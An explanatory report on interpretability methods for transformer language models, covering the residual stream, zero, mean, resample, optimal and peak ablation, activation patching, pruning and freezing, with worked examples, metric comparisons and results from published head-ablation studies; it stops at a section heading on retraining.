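# Ablating, patching, pruning and freezing parts of trained transformers to find out what they do

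## The parts of a transformer and four ways to intervene on them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text and produces a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until these scores fit the training text, and nobody chooses what each part of the network ends up doing. To find out what a part does, researchers can switch it off, replace what it computes or delete it, and then measure how the model's predictions change. A component is any part that researchers can single out in this way, from one neuron to a whole layer. These experiments require access to the weights and to the intermediate values of the computation, so most published ones use open models such as GPT-2, which are far smaller than current frontier models.

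### One prediction, step by step

Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one in its embedding matrix. Each vector is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for some large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. Every later part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it, so a later part can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

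The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer begins with an attention block, the only place where information moves from one token position to another. The block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes an attention weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

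$$\text{head}^{l,h}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a^{l,h}_{ij}\;x^{l-1}_j\,W^{l,h}_V\,W^{l,h}_O$$

where $x^{l-1}_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ when the layer begins. The matrix $W_V$ shrinks each vector to the head's own smaller size, often 64 or 128 numbers, and $W_O$ expands the result back to $d$. The attention weights come from two further matrices, which produce a "query" for position $i$ and a "key" for position $j$; the better the two match, the larger the weight. At the position of "in", a head with most of its weight on "Colosseum" would add information about the landmark at the very place where the model must name a city.

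In code, the $W_O$ matrices of a layer's heads form a single matrix, the output projection. The code lays the heads' small vectors end to end and multiplies the resulting long vector by this matrix. Elhage and colleagues split the matrix into one block per head and show that the product equals the sum of the separate head outputs, as in the formula above. Each head has its own slice of the vector before the projection, but every number after it mixes contributions from all heads, so the correct place to remove a head is at the projection's input. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an audit of existing code for GPT-2 that zeroed a head-sized slice after the projection. That code removed every head's contribution to some of the output numbers and left the intended head's contribution to the rest.

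The MLP, or feed-forward network, comes after attention and works on each position separately. Each neuron $u$ takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and applies a fixed non-linear function to get one number, its activation $n_u$. The activation scales the neuron's output vector $w_u$, and the MLP adds the sum $\sum_u n_u w_u$ to the stream. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

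Before each block, and again after the last layer, the model normalises the vector by subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and rescaling with learned weights. (Llama 2 and many other models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square.) The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

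### A sum with removable terms

Because every block adds to the stream, the final vector at the last position $n$ is a plain sum of the token's embedding $x^0_n$ and the outputs of all components:

$$x^L_n = x^0_n+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{head}^{l,h}_n+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{MLP}^l_n$$

Ignoring normalisation, the logits are this sum times $W_U$, so each component adds its own contribution to every logit. If a researcher removes one term, the stream still carries the others, and later layers can run on what remains. In a network without the running sum, where each layer's output is the next layer's only input, zeroing one layer would erase everything that came before it.

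Subtracting one term can also change the others. Later components take the edited stream as their input, so their terms change too, and the total effect of an intervention can differ from the direct effect of the missing term. Normalisation uses the standard deviation of the whole vector, so removing one large term changes the scale of all the others. Ferrando and colleagues note that normalisation becomes a linear map plus a constant if one treats the standard deviation as fixed, which is only an approximation once someone has edited the stream.

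### Why researchers began to intervene

Attention weights form a readable map from token to token. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) argues that these maps are useful for forming hypotheses but do not establish what drives a model's output. Early work often treated them as explanations of a model's decisions, and the paper describes two 2019 studies that challenged this interpretation. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the highest attention weights often changed little, while removing low-attention tokens sometimes wrecked the prediction.

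Probes have a similar limitation. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property. But probing doesn't involve the model's output, so a probe would be just as accurate if no later layer used that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the information and observe the output.

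### Ablation, activation patching, pruning and freezing

An intervention on an activation halts the forward pass (one run of the model on one input) once a component has computed its output $c(x)$, puts another value $\tilde h$ in its place and lets the run continue. Ferrando and colleagues write the result as

$$f\big(x \mid \text{do}(c(x)=\tilde h)\big)$$

and compare it with the ordinary output $f(x)$.

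Ablation uses a $\tilde h$ that carries no information about the current input. The simplest choice is a vector of zeros. Another is the component's average output over many texts, and the choice affects the results. If a behaviour persists after the ablation, the model either did not need what the component computed from this input or had another way to get it.

Activation patching takes $\tilde h$ from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the basic version with two prompts and three forward passes. The first pass runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and records the activations. The second runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and yields "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two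 prompts.

Patching gives more control than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with the same landmark. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" contain many facts: the text is in English, it states a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation damages the output if any of these facts mattered. A patch from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while a patch from an Italian version of the prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark.

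Pruning permanently removes components or weights from the model. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, on Neel Nanda's website, uses the word for setting a neuron's activation to zero, which is an ablation in this report's terms. To prune a neuron, a researcher deletes its input weights and its output vector. To prune a head, they delete its block of the output projection and the matrices that feed it. A model with one head pruned computes exactly what the full model would compute with that head set to zero on every input. In practice, pruning also differs from ablation because researchers tend to remove many parts at once, using some ranking of importance, and may retrain what is left. They can also select the parts during training. Kadem and Zheng describe a method from Voita and colleagues (2019) that gives each head a learnable on-off mask and adds a penalty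 that favours fewer active heads.

Researchers use "freezing" for two unrelated procedures. One is freezing weights, which means keeping chosen parameters fixed while training updates the others. A frozen layer still runs on every input, and its activations still change as the layers before it learn. This experiment tests whether the rest of the model can learn a task without any change in the frozen part. It does not test what would happen if that part were absent.

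To freeze activations is to hold them, during one forward pass, at values recorded earlier, with no training at all. Elhage and colleagues did this in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. They wanted to know how much the model gains from chains of heads, in which a second-layer head copies onward what a first-layer head has already copied. The procedure went as follows:

1. They ran the model once and saved all the attention weights.
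2. They ran it again with those weights forced back in, saved each head's output, and added zeros to the stream in its place. Only the path straight from embedding to logits remained.
3. They ran it a third time, again with the saved attention weights, and added the head outputs saved in step 2. This restored what heads contribute singly, without the chains.

The fall in loss (the model's prediction error) from step 2 to step 3 is the gain from single heads, and the remaining difference between step 3 and the intact model is the gain from chains. The chains added little in this very small model. Without the freeze, the zeros in step 2 would also have changed where the second-layer heads attend, and the loss would have combined that effect with the one being studied.

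Interventions on activations and on weights can also locate different things. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares the two on a base model and a specialised version of it. Moving activations from the specialised model into the base model shows where the relevant information takes effect during a run, while moving weights gives evidence about which parameters that information comes from.

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | When | Reversible? | Question it answers |
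|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | An activation, to an uninformative value | Inference | Yes, the next run is normal | Does the behaviour depend on what this component computes from the input? |
| Activation patching | An activation, to its value from another run | Inference | Yes | Does this component carry the difference between the two runs? |
| Pruning | Weights, by removal | After training, or during it | Only from a saved copy | How much can the model lose and still perform? |
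| Freezing weights | The other weights, by training | Training | The frozen part is intact; the rest has changed | Can the rest learn the task around this part? |
| Freezing activations | Nothing in the frozen activations, which keep recorded values while other parts change | Inference | Yes | How much of an effect passes through these activations? |

### Measuring the damage

All these experiments end with a comparison of outputs, and the measure can decide the verdict. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token gets the highest score. Log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct token. Logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. KL divergence compares the whole next-token distribution $P$ of the original model with the distribution $Q$ of the edited one:

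$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "Rome", "Paris" and "London", and the correct answer is "Rome". Edit A removes a head that had added 1.5 to the logit of "Rome". Edit B removes another head that had lowered the logit of "London" by 4. Neither edit changes anything else.

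| | Original | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (Rome, Paris, London) | 4, 2, 1 | 2.5, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 5 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Answer correct? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Log-probability of "Rome" | −0.17 | −0.60 | −1.35 |
| Logit difference, Rome − Paris | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| KL divergence from original | 0 | 0.20 | 1.01 |

Edit A doesn't change accuracy, although it reduces the logit difference by three quarters. Edit B makes the model answer "London", which is wrong, but the logit difference doesn't show this because it only compares "Rome" with "Paris". KL divergence rises after both edits, but it would also rise if an edit made the model more confident in "Rome", so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the edit did harm.

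Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, and where these disagree they trust the logit difference most. Their reason is that the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so a component that adds 1.5 to one logit shifts the logit difference by 1.5 whatever the other components do, up to normalisation. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Log-probability has a milder version of this problem, since it barely moves once the model is nearly certain. The logit difference can also mislead. If the model starts out favouring the wrong answer, an edit that damages the model indiscriminately will lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

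In patching experiments researchers often rescale the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where "clean" is the run on the original prompt, "corrupted" the run on the altered prompt, and "patched" the altered run with one clean activation restored. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean performance in full. With logit differences of 2, −1 and 0.5 for the clean, corrupted and patched runs, the score is 0.5.

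Zhang and Nanda also tested how much the choice of measure matters in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two heads that make the correct name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping a name, they found one of these heads using probability and both using logit difference or KL divergence. Accuracy works poorly for this kind of search because many heads contribute a little and few change the answer on their own. Heimersheim and Nanda find it better suited to the end of an investigation, when a researcher has a candidate set of components and wants to know whether the model still gets the answer right.

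## Ablating an attention head: what takes the place of its output

To ablate an attention head, a researcher has to replace its output with something, because the model adds whatever is there to the residual stream. The replacement must not depend on the current prompt, but many vectors meet that condition, and the measured damage can differ by several times between them. A report that "removing" a head hurt the model is hard to interpret without knowing which replacement the researchers used.

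### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Let $c(x)$ be the head's output on prompt $x$, and let $D$ be the collection of prompts on which the researcher tests the model. Four replacements $\tilde h$ are in use:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & \tilde h = 0\\
\text{mean:}\quad & \tilde h = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\,[c(x')]\\
\text{resample:}\quad & \tilde h = c(x'),\quad x'\sim D \text{ drawn independently of } x\\
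\text{optimal:}\quad & \tilde h = a^*=\arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,L\big(f(x\mid \text{do}(c(x)=a)),\,f(x)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $L$ measures how far the edited model's output lies from the original model's output, for example as a KL divergence.

Zero ablation removes everything the head writes to the residual stream, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Later layers were trained with that constant part present, so removing it may change their outputs a lot.

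Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the head's output and removes only the variation between prompts. Which part is constant depends on $D$. If every test prompt asks for a person's name, the mean includes whatever the head does to make names likelier in general, so the ablation can't reveal that contribution. The mean can also be a vector that the head never produces, for example when the head writes one vector for French text and another for English.

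Resample ablation replaces the head's output with a vector the head produces on a different prompt. This removes the head's information about the current prompt and adds information about the other one. If the current prompt is about the Colosseum and the other is about the Eiffel Tower, later layers may receive information about the Eiffel Tower from this head and about the Colosseum from other components. The procedure is the same as activation patching, except that the researcher picks the other prompt at random.

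Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with the constant vector that harms the model's performance least on $D$. This removes the same variation as mean ablation, but the constant may not resemble any output of the head.

All four are total ablations, which is Li and Janson's term in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* for ablations whose replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt. Some researchers have added random noise to the head's output instead, but this is only a partial ablation because the sum still contains the original value.

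### A worked example

Suppose a head writes a single number, $h=4+s$, where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. A later part of the model predicts $s$ by computing $h-4$, which is always right in the intact model. If a researcher replaces $h$ with a constant $a$, the mean squared error becomes

$$\tfrac12(a-4-1)^2+\tfrac12(a-4+1)^2=(a-4)^2+1$$

| Replacement | Prediction of $s$ | Mean squared error |
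|---|---|---|
| Zero ($a=0$) | Always −4 | 17 |
| Mean ($a=4$) | Always 0 | 1 |
| Resample ($4+s'$, with a fresh random $s'$) | +1 or −1 at random | 2 |
| Optimal ($a=4$) | Always 0 | 1 |

Under resampling, the random sign matches the true sign half the time, giving an error of 0, and differs from it half the time, giving an error of 4.

No constant can achieve an error below 1, because a constant carries no information about $s$. Zero ablation adds another 16 because it also removes the 4, which does not depend on $s$. The head therefore looks 17 times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

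The mean, 4, is the optimal constant here even though the head only ever outputs 3 or 5. According to Li and Janson, the mean is optimal when the researcher measures squared distance between the model's outputs with and without the ablation, and the rest of the model is linear in the head's output, with coefficients that don't vary with that output.

The mean and the optimal constant can differ if the later part is non-linear. Suppose it computes $\max(0,h-4)$, so that the intact model outputs 1 when $s=+1$ and 0 when $s=-1$. Setting $h$ to its mean, 4, makes the output always 0, with a mean squared error of 1/2. Setting it to 4.5 makes the output always 1/2, with an error of only 1/4, so 4.5 is the optimal constant. Resampling and zero ablation also have an error of 1/2 here, although zero ablation was by far the worst method before. Real transformers have non-linear steps in every layer,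 and researchers usually measure KL divergence rather than squared error, so there is no general reason to expect the mean to be optimal.

### Deriving and testing optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed the method in 2024. They start by asking how well the model could have done on a task without the component. They split the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the current prompt, and spoofing, which is the harm from false information in the replacement. A spoofed model may treat the prompt as a different one, or it may produce nonsense because it receives a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

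They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible output would be 50% for each label. The KL divergence from the original output would be $\ln 2\approx0.69$, which reflects the value of the missing information. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the KL divergence is infinite, which overstates that value.

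The case for the optimal constant rests on a short proof. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the constant $a$ replaces the component. Any total ablation uses some vector $A$, fixed or random, that is independent of the prompt, so its expected loss is an average of $g$ over the possible values of $A$:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]\;\ge\;\min_a g(a)=g(a^*)$$

No total ablation can do less damage than the optimal constant, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Any extra damage from another total ablation must come from spoofing, since the constant removes just as much information about the prompt. The loss at $a^*$ may also include some spoofing, because it might be that no value is neutral for the model. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which finds a good constant but not necessarily the best one.

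Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Zhang and Nanda also used. They ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. If the proof is applied to these figures, spoofing accounted for about two thirds of the typical damage from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

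The proof leads us to expect lower damage, so finding it doesn't show that the method ranks components better. To test the rankings, Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from activation patching, using the same sentences with different random names. Such a patch changes little besides the names, so it should cause little spoofing. The rank correlation with patching (1 would mean an identical order) was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. This is better evidence for the method than lower damage, though it comes from one task in one small model.

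A second test concerned circuits, small sets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a behaviour by themselves. The researcher keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuits for the name task had a KL divergence 88% lower under optimal ablation than under resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 32% lower than under patching.

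Li and Janson also examined circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for two tasks: the name task, and one in which GPT-2 small completes a year so that a war ends after it began. Under optimal ablation, an automatic search found circuits of the same size with 29% less damage than the handmade ones on the name task and 42% less on the year task. Under the other methods, automatic circuits had 84–85% less damage on the name task and 70–84% less on the year task, even though they were smaller than the handmade ones. Li and Janson think the handmade circuits were good but looked bad because of spoofing from the ablated components.

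That may be right, but the comparison favors optimal ablation. When it replaces hundreds of components at once, each with a vector trained for the task, those vectors can together supply whatever the correct answers have in common. They contain no information about the individual prompt, but they could make a small circuit look more complete than it would in an ordinary run.

The same technique can find the layer after which attention stops bringing in new information. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Li and Janson replaced the attention outputs at the last token position with trained constants in every layer after a chosen one. When they started at around layer 35, the loss relative to the original model was below 0.01, so attention in the last dozen layers brought almost no prompt-specific information to the position where the model makes its prediction.

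### Peak ablation

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, also from 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed a constant that requires no training. They worked with the individual numbers in the heads' small vectors, before the output projection. Most of these numbers were distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, which would explain why zero and mean ablation often give similar results. A minority were centred elsewhere or had two peaks.

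Pochinkov and colleagues hypothesise that each number has a default value, which it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that replacements far from this default add noise to the stream. Peak ablation sets each number to its most common value. The researcher sorts the recorded values into narrow bins of width $\epsilon$, finds the fullest bin and takes its midpoint:

$$\tilde h = y_{k_{\max}}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

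where $y_{k_{\max}}$ is the lower edge of that bin. For a number with two peaks, the mean can fall in the gap between them, and peak ablation avoids that. But a common value isn't always a safe one. In the first version of the worked example, peak ablation would set $h$ to 3 or 5 and give an error of 2, twice that of the mean.

The experiments covered two text generators, OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B; RoBERTa Large, which fills in masked words; and ViT Base, an image classifier. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen numbers in steps of 10% and repeated this with three random seeds. At 50%, the accuracies were as follows:

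| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 26.0–29.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 16.1–24.8% |
| ViT Base | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three text models, by small margins. In ViT, the differences between the three constants were within the variation between seeds. The order changed again at 90% ablation. In RoBERTa, zero ablation then gave the highest accuracy (11.2%, against 6.4% for peak ablation), while resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss. So the least damaging method depended on the model, how much of it was ablated and how damage was measured.

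The poor results for resampling call for caution because Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from runs on random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. This is a much more drastic change than Li and Janson's resampling from other prompts of the same task. The experiment also spread its ablations across all heads, so it shows which constant best preserves general prediction when much of the attention output is missing, rather than which one gives the fairest assessment of a single head.

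### Activations the model never meets

A common objection to ablation experiments is that they put the model into a state that training never produced. If the model then fails, the cause may be the unfamiliar state, in which case the failure would be weak evidence about what the head does.

Li and Janson accept the premise but think a strict ban on unnatural combinations of activations would rule out nearly every internal intervention. The activations inside a model nearly determine one another. A neuron's value, for example, can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing any one activation creates a combination that has almost no chance of occurring naturally. They suggest asking instead whether the replacement misleads later layers. An unusual value does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would have to the original, while a natural value, such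 as one from a resampled prompt, can do great harm.

One could also train the model to cope with ablation. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training. If it were applied to whole components, the model would learn to treat a zero as "no information", and zero ablation would then measure the effect of deleting a component fairly well. But retraining produces a different model from the one under study. Li and Janson add that dropout tends to spread the same work over many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does.

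The objection matters far less when an ablation does little damage. If the model still performs a task well with the head's output replaced by something independent of the prompt, it can do the task without that head's information, however odd its internal state was. Heavy damage is ambiguous, and running a second ablation method helps to interpret it. If zero ablation severely damages the behaviour and mean ablation doesn't, later layers probably depended on the constant part of the head's output. If even a carefully trained constant leaves heavy damage, the head's prompt-specific information is more likely to have mattered.

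### Flattening attention is different from removing the output

Some researchers intervene earlier, on the scores from which a head computes its attention weights. Setting one position's score to a huge negative number works as a mask: after the softmax, that position has a weight of zero and the others share the rest. Doing the same to every position has a different effect, because the softmax responds only to differences between scores. If all scores equal $-C$, the weight from position $i$ to each permitted position $j$ is

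$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{-C}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{-C}}=\frac{1}{i}$$

whatever the size of $C$. The head's output becomes

$$\text{head}_i=\frac1i\sum_{j\le i}x_j\,W_VW_O$$

which is the plain average of what it could have copied from each position. Take "The Colosseum is in" and count each word as one token. A head that had 90% of its attention on "Colosseum" would have 25% there after flattening, so it would still pass on some information about the landmark. Flattening removes the head's ability to select. It is only a partial ablation, because the output still depends on the prompt.

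Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, describe such a mask, which replaces all of a head's scores with $-10^9$. They state that the attention weights then approach zero, but by the calculation above, the formula gives uniform weights. Code that sets the weights to zero after the softmax would give zero output (bias terms aside).

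Patel and colleagues studied retrieval heads, which attend to the word the model is copying from its context, and "retrieval-transition" heads, which attend to a word in one language while the model writes its translation. They masked 25 heads at a time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured accuracy on grade-school maths problems in four languages. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 6.7% when they masked retrieval-transition heads, to 38.9% when they masked retrieval heads, and to 52.0% when they masked random heads.

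These differences are large enough that the masked heads clearly matter in some way. If the code follows the formula, though, the model still received an average of the whole context from each masked head, and some of the damage may come from that. The mask would also affect some heads more than others, because flattening changes a sharply focused head much more than one that already spreads its attention widely. Patel and colleagues chose their heads for where they focus, so the random heads may have been changed less. Repeating the test by replacing each head's output with its mean would settle this.

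*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, by Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), presents the reverse case. The method has the name "undifferentiated attention", which suggests flattening, but it multiplies all four of a head's weight matrices by a tiny number $\varepsilon$. Shrinking $W_Q$ and $W_K$ pushes the scores towards zero and so flattens the attention. Shrinking $W_V$ and $W_O$ also scales down the output:

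$$\text{head}_i\approx\varepsilon^2\cdot\frac1i\sum_{j\le i}x_j\,W_VW_O$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, a millionth of the flat average would remain, so in practice this is zero ablation. In models with bias terms the factor can be $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, which would still leave only a thousandth.

Yang and colleagues gave models a written account of someone turning around in a room and asked which object would be in view at the end, allowing "unknown" as an answer. When they ablated one late head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 65.78% to 40.73%. They interpret the head as a general preference for cautious answers. Zero ablation suits that hypothesis well because, if the head pushes towards "unknown" by a similar amount on every prompt, its mean output includes that push, and mean ablation over these prompts would have left most of it in place.

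### Keeping later attention patterns as recorded

Whatever replaces a head's output, removing the head can change where later heads attend, because they compute their queries and keys from the edited residual stream. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) describe a method that excludes this effect, called pattern-preserving ablation. The researcher records the attention weights in an intact run, then reuses them in a second run in which only the chosen head's output is set to zero. Elhage and colleagues froze attention weights in much the same way.

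Let $x_j$ be the stream in the intact run and $x'_j$ the stream after the ablation. A later head then outputs

$$\text{full ablation: }\sum_{j\le i}a'_{ij}\,x'_j\,W_VW_O\qquad\quad\text{pattern-preserving: }\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x'_j\,W_VW_O$$

where $a'_{ij}$ are the weights recomputed from the edited stream. In both versions the later head copies edited content, and later MLPs also work on the edited stream. Only full ablation lets the head look somewhere else. Comparing the two gives an idea of how much of the damage passes through changed attention patterns. Pattern-preserving ablation has an unnatural side of its own, since the recorded weights no longer match the stream that the later heads receive.

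Aoyama and Wilcox removed heads one at a time to see whether a model's word predictions would move closer to human reading times. They used small GPT-2-style models with one or two layers, and Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The two kinds of ablation gave similar results, and they reported those from the pattern-preserving version. In a one-layer model the two must agree, because there are no later heads. The agreement is more informative for the Pythia models, which have 6 to 24 layers, but it was shown only for single heads and one unusual measure.

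The choice should matter much more for heads that mainly affect where other heads attend. For example, when a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes it the likely next token. It finds the B using the output of a head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token that came before it. Full ablation of the earlier head should stop the induction head from finding the B. Under pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head would still attend to the B and could still copy it, so the earlier head would appear to contribute almost nothing.

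## How many attention heads a model can lose

In 2019, several groups of researchers removed attention heads from trained transformers and found that the models often worked almost as well as before. The removed heads can still matter, because the number of heads a model can lose depends on whether researchers remove them one at a time or together, whether they train the model further afterwards, and what they measure.

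### Removing one head at a time

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied an English-to-French translation model. Its encoder processes the English sentence, and its decoder produces the French one. The model uses three kinds of attention. Encoder self-attention moves information between the English words, decoder self-attention does the same for the French words produced so far, and encoder-decoder attention brings information from the English sentence to the decoder. The model has 96 heads of each kind, 16 in each of 6 layers.

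Michel and colleagues zeroed the output of one encoder self-attention head at a time and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly (at the 1% level), and 4 of those 8 improved it. No single removal lowered the score by more than 0.53 points. Chance would produce about one significant result in 96 tests at this level, so most of the eight effects are probably real. The other 88 removals may also have had effects too small for the test to detect.

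Michel and colleagues found similar results for BERT, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also repeated the removals on text from other domains. In both models, the effects of removing each head on the original test set and on the new one had a correlation above 0.5, so the important heads were partly the same.

Michel and colleagues then cut one layer at a time down to its single best head. BERT's performance did not drop significantly for any layer. Cutting most layers of the translation model had little effect, but cutting the last encoder-decoder layer to one head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. These figures somewhat understate the losses because the best head was chosen on the same sentences used for scoring. When they chose it on separate data, cutting that layer lowered the score by 18.89 BLEU, and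 only half of the translation model's layers could be cut without a significant change.

A model can lose a head with an obvious job without a significant change in its score. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) tested the removal of single heads from a model that summarises news articles. Some of its heads focused on neighbouring words, and one focused on place names. The only removal that significantly changed ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, was that of a head the training procedure had specifically set up to copy words from the article.

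The model may have had other ways to get the same information. The measure may also have been too coarse, since a summary that names the wrong town loses only a word or two of overlap. Baan and colleagues also trained a second model from different random starting weights, and it had no head that focused on places.

### Ranking heads by the gradient

Testing every combination of heads is impossible, so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads and removed them in order. Their score comes from asking how the model's loss would respond to turning a head down slightly. Let $o_h(x)$ be the output of head $h$ on text $x$, with the vectors for all positions laid end to end. Multiply it by a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 after removal. If the loss $\mathcal{L}$ were a straight line in $\xi_h$, its slope at 1 would give the whole effect of removal:

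$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h=0)-\mathcal{L}(\xi_h=1)\;\approx\;-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h=1}$$

The switch affects the loss only through the product $\xi_h\,o_h(x)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h=1}=o_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_h(x)}$$

The importance score is the average size of this quantity over many texts:

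$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,o_h(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial o_h(x)}\right|$$

One forward pass and one backward pass (which computes gradients, as in training) are enough to score every head on a text, whereas removing heads one at a time takes a separate evaluation for each head. Michel and colleagues also rescaled the scores within each layer.

They found the absolute value crucial because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.5 on half of the texts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest. The plain average of these changes is 0, even though the head affects the loss on every text, while the average of their absolute values is 0.5.

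We should expect this cancellation for every head in a well-trained model. Multiplying a head's output by $\xi_h$ has the same effect as multiplying its block of the output projection by $\xi_h$, and training has already adjusted that block to reduce the average loss. At a minimum of the loss, no small change to the weights lowers the average loss further, so the plain average of the slope is zero however useful the head is.

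The absolute value also gives a head that harms every prediction the same score as one that helps every prediction by the same amount. And the slope only describes the effect of a small change in $\xi_h$. If the loss were $(1-\xi_h)^2$, the slope at $\xi_h=1$ would be 0, but removing the head would raise the loss by 1.

Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring ones and without retraining. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance clearly fell, and beyond that it dropped sharply. For BERT models fine-tuned on other tasks, the limit was as high as 60% for judging the sentiment of film reviews and 50% for judging grammar and recognising paraphrases. Ordering the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone gave worse results than ordering them by $I_h$.

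Translation depended more on encoder-decoder attention than on self-attention. Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads made translation quality collapse, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the self-attention heads left in either the encoder or the decoder.

Some heads became dispensable only as training progressed. Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning on a smaller German-to-English model at different points in its training. During the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the BLEU score.

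### Retraining while the heads disappear

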